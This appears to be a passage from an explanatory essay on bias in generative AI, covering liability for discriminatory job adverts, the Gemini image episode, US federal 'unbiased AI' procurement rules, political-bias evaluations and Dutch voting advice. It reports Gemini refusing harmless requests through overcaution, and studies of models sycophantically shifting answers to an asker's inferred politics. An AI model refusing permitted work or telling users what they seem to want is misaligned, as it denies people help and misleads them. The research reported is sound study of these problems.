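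The objection that providers cannot foresee how a model will be used is strong for unusual uses but weak for job advertisements. Writing business text is one of the most obvious uses of a chatbot, and a provider can easily test whether neutral requests produce masculine advertisements. The objection is stronger against holding the provider responsible for what this manager did, because the manager concealed the purpose of the request.

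*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) uses four case studies to show how a system that discriminates can pass common tests and go into use. A model could produce balanced job advertisements in a provider's test and still write a discriminatory one when a manager asks for it. The employer is better placed to notice this, since it can compare the requests, the advertisements and the applicants. Raman and colleagues accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability, and publishing an evaluation would not compensate anyone who was discriminated against.

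The two proposals would work better together. Liability would give companies a reason to test, and the test results would help a court divide the cost among the companies. The main danger of joint liability is that providers would forbid hiring uses in their terms and then do nothing to enforce the ban. A law would have to prevent such a clause from releasing them from liability to the victim.

### When the user asks for the content

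A provider can sometimes anticipate what users will request, so it might share responsibility for the advertisement even though the manager obtained it on purpose. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for search suggestions that violated someone's rights if it failed to take reasonable measures after learning of them. Hacker and colleagues think courts could apply similar reasoning to language models and expect both providers and deployers to use filters, monitor output and respond to complaints.

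The July 2026 amendments contain a more detailed rule, which applies from 2 December 2026 but covers only sexual images made without consent and material showing child sexual abuse. Providers may not market a system intended to generate such material. They also may not market a system from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material without significant technical changes, unless the system has reasonable safeguards. Deployers break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of generating such material, so accidental output doesn't count. People who use AI for private purposes are not deployers under the Act. This would exclude many of those who provoked Grok's output, although criminal law may still apply to them.

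Lawmakers could copy this structure for discriminatory output, but the safeguards would be harder to design. A sexual image of a real person is usually recognisable, whereas a changing-room style of writing might be fine in a rugby club's newsletter but exclusionary in an engineering firm's advertisement. A filter that blocked the style everywhere would also block plenty of lawful writing.

For job advertisements, a provider could reasonably be expected to prevent biased answers to neutral requests, refuse explicit requests to discourage women from applying, and perhaps warn users about one-sided wording. Beyond that, the employer should be responsible, because it knows the job, chose the manager and can read the advertisement before publishing it.

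## Google's Gemini images and the US federal rule on neutral AI

A provider that tries to remove one bias from its model can introduce another. Google did this in February 2024 with the image generator in its Gemini chatbot. The Trump administration later cited what appears to be the same episode as a reason to restrict which models the US government may buy.

### The bias Google tried to correct

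Image generators learn from captioned pictures, mostly taken from the web. In 2023, Bloomberg journalists had the image generator Stable Diffusion make 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs, seven of which pay well. Most of the people pictured in the well-paid jobs had light skin. Women made up about 3% of the pictured judges and 7% of the doctors, compared with 34% of real US judges and 39% of real US doctors. About 70% of the pictured fast-food workers had darker skin, although about 70% of real US fast-food workers are white.

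A developer can reduce this bias by rebalancing the training pictures, training the model further, or changing the user's request before it reaches the generator. In July 2022, OpenAI began changing DALL·E 2 requests that did not specify race or sex. Users worked out the method by asking for a person holding a sign, on which words such as "black" or "female" sometimes appeared. In OpenAI's evaluation, people were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures showed people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

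Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had "tuned" the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. Raghavan does not describe the tuning. Some users got replies from Gemini saying that it had added ethnic terms to their requests, a method DALL·E 2 used, but a chatbot's description of its own workings is weak evidence.

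### The pictures of February 2024

About three weeks after the launch, users noticed that Gemini varied people's race even when the historical record made it clear. They asked for images of Vikings, popes and German soldiers of the Second World War, and posted the results. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over apparent refusals to show white people at all. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February. Google restored the function that August with a newer image model.

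Raghavan blames tuning that did not account for requests that clearly should not show a range of people, and a model that became much too cautious over time and refused harmless requests. He gives no figures for either fault, and the screenshots can't be used to estimate them because people shared the most absurd results.

Some of these users were exploiting a bias, since they had found a systematic tendency and chose requests that would make it look worst. But the case differs from the racist Veo videos. A request for a German soldier in 1943 is neutral, and the user did not ask for anything false, so Google was responsible for the error.

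The historical pictures were plainly wrong, but the right way to depict "a judge" is much less clear. A generator that made 34% of its judges women would match the US workforce, one that made half of them women would treat the sexes equally, and one that followed its training pictures might show almost none. People who want pictures to match the workforce will see an even split as a new bias, while those who want an even split will see 34% as a milder form of the old bias. The same disagreement arises over hiring models that favour women or Black candidates.

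### An order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, which Gizmodo took as an apparent reference to Gemini. The order blames DEI, which it calls one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. It tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

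- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

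Because the neutrality principle uses the word "intentionally," it restricts corrections more than inherited bias. A developer who corrects a slant from the training data may have intentionally built something in, while one who leaves it alone has not. An inherited bias that makes factual answers false would still violate the first principle. The order's definition of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and the concept of unconscious bias, so a company could reasonably wonder whether reducing a model's prejudice against African American English counts as DEI.

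### What agencies must ask suppliers for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set out the detailed rules in a memo of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Every new contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report biased answers.

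Suppliers show compliance mainly through documents:

| Always required | At the agency's discretion |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable uses | How training affected factual accuracy |
| A summary of the model, system or data, often with test scores | Standing instructions and content filters |
| Guides for users | Results and methods of the supplier's bias tests |
| A way for users to report answers that break the principles | Changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules |

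The memo doesn't require a specific test or set a passing score. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and the order then requires the supplier to pay for removing the model. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

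The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies need only use the guidance for image generators "where practicable", even though the policy's first example was a set of pictures.

### How the rule changed in 2026

The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May about applying the memo to its own purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, tried to write a standard clause, and each draft was milder than the last.

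The March 2026 draft named DEI as an ideological dogma and made suppliers liable for removal costs without first giving them a chance to fix the fault. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft dropped the reference to DEI, required written notice and time to correct the problem, and capped the costs. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still criticized the clause, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints.

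The GSA issued its final clause around the end of September. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Suppliers must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. The clause caps the supplier's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order.

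The clause took effect on 19 October, and the GSA planned to add it to its large standing supply contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording may change again. The executive order still applies, and suppliers must provide documents on the principles if asked.

### Whether the government can buy neutrality

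The best argument for the rule is that a government has to choose its tools by some standard, and accuracy is a sensible one. Federal staff use language models to summarize evidence and answer the public, and the Gemini episode showed that a large company could release a product with an obvious distortion. The rule also does not apply to private sales. Much of what the memo requests, such as standing instructions and bias test results, would help anyone trying to detect a slant, including one in the administration's favour.

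The main argument against the rule is that the government decides what counts as ideological. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. McSherry fears the phrase could become a pretext for rejecting suppliers whose models produce content that officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause still leaves some room for political pressure, though much less than the drafts did.

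That fear has a basis, because the administration's officials asked ChatGPT whether grants related "at all" to DEI and then cancelled them, which suggests it may not define ideology narrowly. Maintaining two versions of a model would also be expensive for suppliers, so a federal preference could change the model everyone else gets. Suppliers could limit this effect by writing standing instructions for government customers, which the memo lists among the features an agency may ask about.

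It is hard to tell whether such pressure has already changed any models. Anthropic trains Claude to respect traditional values as well as progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interprets this as complying with current political demands, but Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before Trump returned to office. Brookings gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as power shifted in Washington.

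### Two companies test for political slant

A supplier that has to document its bias tests must first define political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic published different definitions within five weeks of each other.

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), covering 100 topics from five political angles each. The immigration questions, for example, range from an angry one about "racist border militarization" to one about the country "being invaded". GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

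On a political bias scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Emotional liberal questions drew more biased answers than emotional conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias. That share is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, and 0.01% of a billion answers is still 100,000.

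Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for an essay defending a Democratic policy and a request for one defending the Republican alternative. A model scored well for even-handedness if it helped equally with both.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
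| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. It agreed with GPT-5 about individual pairs 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This suggests the grading was consistent, but both models could make the same mistakes. The two models disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes gave credit for polite answers that did not do what the user had asked.

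The comparison also favoured Claude somewhat, because Anthropic tested it with standing instructions to be even-handed but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. A larger problem is that a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when a user asks for its view.

### Who the model thinks is asking

Most independent researchers measure that lean with questionnaires. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest contained 1,540 Pew Research Center survey questions, and the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered them.

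They measured how far a model's answers were from each party's. For a question with two options, the distance is the difference between the share of the model's answers and the share of the party's supporters that choose a given option. If a model always agrees with a statement that 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support, it is 0.4 from the Democrats and 0.7 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Democrats.

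All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. The researchers then repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions with one sentence added, in which the person asking gave their politics:

| Who was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody identified | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. When asked which answer an unidentified asker wanted, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. They usually guessed that the asker was a researcher or pollster.

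The shift towards Republican answers is convincing, but the explanation for the original lean is less so. When the asker was a retiree or an "ordinary American", the answers moved only slightly to the right, by less than a tenth of the shift for a conservative Republican. If the left lean came mainly from tailoring answers to an imagined academic, a retiree should have made more difference. The models may simply lean left unless a user's prompt shifts their answers. They also started so close to the Democrats that they had little room to move further left, which explains some of the asymmetry.

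OpenAI found that emotional liberal questions swayed models more than emotional conservative ones did, which seems to contradict this. But OpenAI measured departures from objectivity, and a left-leaning model that shifts towards a conservative user may end up nearer the middle. OpenAI also varied the wording of the question, while the other study varied the identity of the asker.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages and 300 configurations. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but the results varied considerably with the language, the instructions and the answer format. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. The lean is therefore well established for ordinary questions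 in American English, but a single score is a poor guide to what a particular user will get.

### Where the lean comes from

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of the political lean in the training data of three open models. It sampled the data and used other language models to label each document left, right or neutral.

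| Data | Stage | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3) | First post-training stage | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preferred answers (OLMo 3) | Second post-training stage | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

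The labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. The team also compared the data with the models' answers on eight issues, such as migration and welfare. If *S* documents support a policy and *O* oppose it, the data's stance is:

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. The stances of the models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 before any post-training and 0.96 after the first post-training stage.

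This suggests that the lean begins in pretraining and that post-training makes it more consistent. Rozado's 2024 tests pointed more towards post-training as the source, because the pretrained models scored near the political centre while the finished chatbots leaned left. But pretrained models often answer questionnaires incoherently, and random answers average out to the centre, so the tests could have missed a real lean in those models.

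The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because they cover only eight issues and the four pretraining collections are so similar to each other (0.96 on average) that a model would correlate strongly even with data it had not been trained on. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation. Feng and colleagues came closer to showing it in 2023. They further pretrained small models on partisan news and social media, and the models' politics generally moved in the same direction as the texts.

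A left-leaning majority in the data also doesn't establish what a neutral model would be. Ceron and colleagues argue for publishing what the data contains, and do not recommend using equal amounts of left- and right-leaning material.

### Voting advice and its effect on users

In the Netherlands, the problem was more complicated than a lean to the left. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested voting advice from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave the chatbots the views of invented voters and compared their advice with that of two established online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

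In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks–PvdA, the main left-wing alliance. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. They almost never put the Christian Democrats or several smaller parties first, even for voters whose views matched those parties exactly. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

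A likely reason is that these two parties dominate what people write about Dutch politics. A model that picks the best-known party on the voter's side makes the same kind of error as an image generator that always draws the most typical judge. A test that measured only left-right bias might have missed this, because the errors towards the two parties would partly cancel out.

In *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested whether people follow biased advice from chatbots. They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a chatbot instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, before and after the conversation. In the other, they played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They exchanged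 three to 20 messages with the chatbot on each task.

People who talked to a slanted chatbot moved towards its side in both tasks, even when its slant opposed their own party. The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary chatbot, because the instructions made the slant unusually strong, and few people have firm views on covenant marriage. It also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted. Participants who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, though the correlation was weak.
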